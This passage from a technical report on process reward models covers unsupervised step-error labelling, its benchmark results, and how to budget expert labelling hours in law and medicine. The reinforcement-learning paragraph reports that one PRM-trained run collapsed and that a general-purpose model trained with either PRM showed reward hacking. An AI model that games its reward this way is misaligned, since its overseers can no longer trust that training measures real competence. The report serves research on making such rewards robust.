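Gadetsky and colleagues use neither step labels nor reference answers. They assume that a language model's probabilities already indicate roughly which steps are wrong. To get these probabilities, they place a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability the model assigns to that sign.

Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after the first step of the bicycle chain, 0.8 after the second and 0.3 after the third. Considering only those three steps, the possible positions of the first error score as follows:

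| First error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.22 |

Step 3 has the highest probability. If the model had not applied the Code's exception and had given step 3 a plus sign with probability 0.9, "none" would have the highest probability, at 0.65.

The method scores several chains together, so the signs on earlier chains act as examples for later ones. The joint score can become very high only because every chain has its error in the same position, so the researchers added a correction to prevent this. They then trained a PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores, using the chains from PRM800K without their labels.

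All the tests were in mathematics. Across ProcessBench's four sets of problems, the PRM's average F1 score for locating errors was 48, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each chain separately. PRMs trained on human labels locate errors better. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM scored 60.1% and a counterpart trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 60.0%. This is weak evidence that human labels were unnecessary, because all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

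Reinforcement learning with the PRM trained on human labels collapsed within 50 rounds for one mathematics model. With the unsupervised PRM, training ran to the end without visible reward hacking, and the resulting model solved 82.9% of a set of 500 problems, compared with 80.1% after training with rewards for correct final answers. With a general-purpose model, however, both PRMs led to reward hacking. The researchers haven't established why the unsupervised PRM was more robust with the mathematics model.

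The method is attractive for professional fields because a wrong answer key can't affect it. But the model would treat a popular misreading of a statute as plausible, and nothing in the training would correct it. *P2S* (2026) describes related reward methods for general questions, which use a model's certainty or the probability it gives the reference answer. Rewards based on certainty alone have the same weakness.

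### Spending a fixed number of expert hours

Experts can correct errors that all the models share, but their time is scarce. Suppose a developer can pay experts for 100 hours. At seven and a half minutes per step, the middle of the range for REVEAL's annotators, they could label 800 steps. In the comparison below, which uses invented rates, the machine sources disagree on 20% of steps, and the labels are wrong on 40% of those steps and 3% of the rest, or 10.4% overall.

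| Steps reviewed | Wrong labels found | 95% interval for the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 at random | 83 | ±2.1 points |
| 800 disputed | 320 | No estimate |
| 400 disputed and 400 agreed | 172 | ±1.6 points |

Reviewing only disputed steps finds the most errors but misses those that the sources share. The mixed sample finds twice as many errors as the random one. It also gives a more precise estimate of the overall error rate, provided the developer weights the error rate in each half by that group's share of the dataset (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 3%). These advantages depend on disagreement being a good sign of error. *DC-W2S* gives mixed support for this, since PRMs trained on its disputed labels were worse for gene questions but sometimes better for disease questions.

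Disputed steps may also take longer to settle. According to Kamoi and colleagues, even in mathematics, ProcessBench discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because the human annotators agreed too little. In law or medicine, a developer should probably budget for a second expert on disputed steps, which would halve the number reviewed.

Spreading the hours over many fields is hard to justify. Splitting 800 labels across fourteen fields leaves about 57 for each, which widens the confidence interval for any one field to about ±8 points. If one step in ten contains a mistake, 57 steps include about six mistaken ones, too few to estimate what share of mistakes the labeller catches. If all 800 labels were in law, they would include about 80 mistaken steps.

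Reading whole chains is usually more efficient than reading scattered steps, because an expert can't judge the sixth step without reading the first five. VersaPRM's chains average about six steps, so 800 labels would cover nearly 140 chains. Errors within a chain tend to be related, so the intervals would be somewhat wider than in the table.

None of these plans would clean a large dataset by hand. At the assumed error rate, a dataset the size of VersaPRM's would contain about 50,000 wrong labels, and the most productive plan would correct 320 of them. MedPRMBench had every record reviewed, which took 86 physicians. Projects with less money would do better to use expert time to change how the machine labels steps.

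Published results give some support for this. In work by Murugaboopathy and colleagues, feedback on strictness made GPT-5-mini agree more closely with human labellers, and specific criteria did the same for a judge of health answers compared with experts. Neither result covers step labels in law, biology or economics, so how best to use the hours in those fields is still a matter of judgement.

A developer could reasonably start with one field and have experts label a mixed sample without seeing the machine's labels. If the experts found that the judge kept missing the exception for merchants' signed promises, the developer could add that rule to the judge's prompt and relabel every contract question. The developer would need to save some of the experts' hours to check the new labels on chains they hadn't yet read, because the judge might start applying the new rule to people who aren't merchants.
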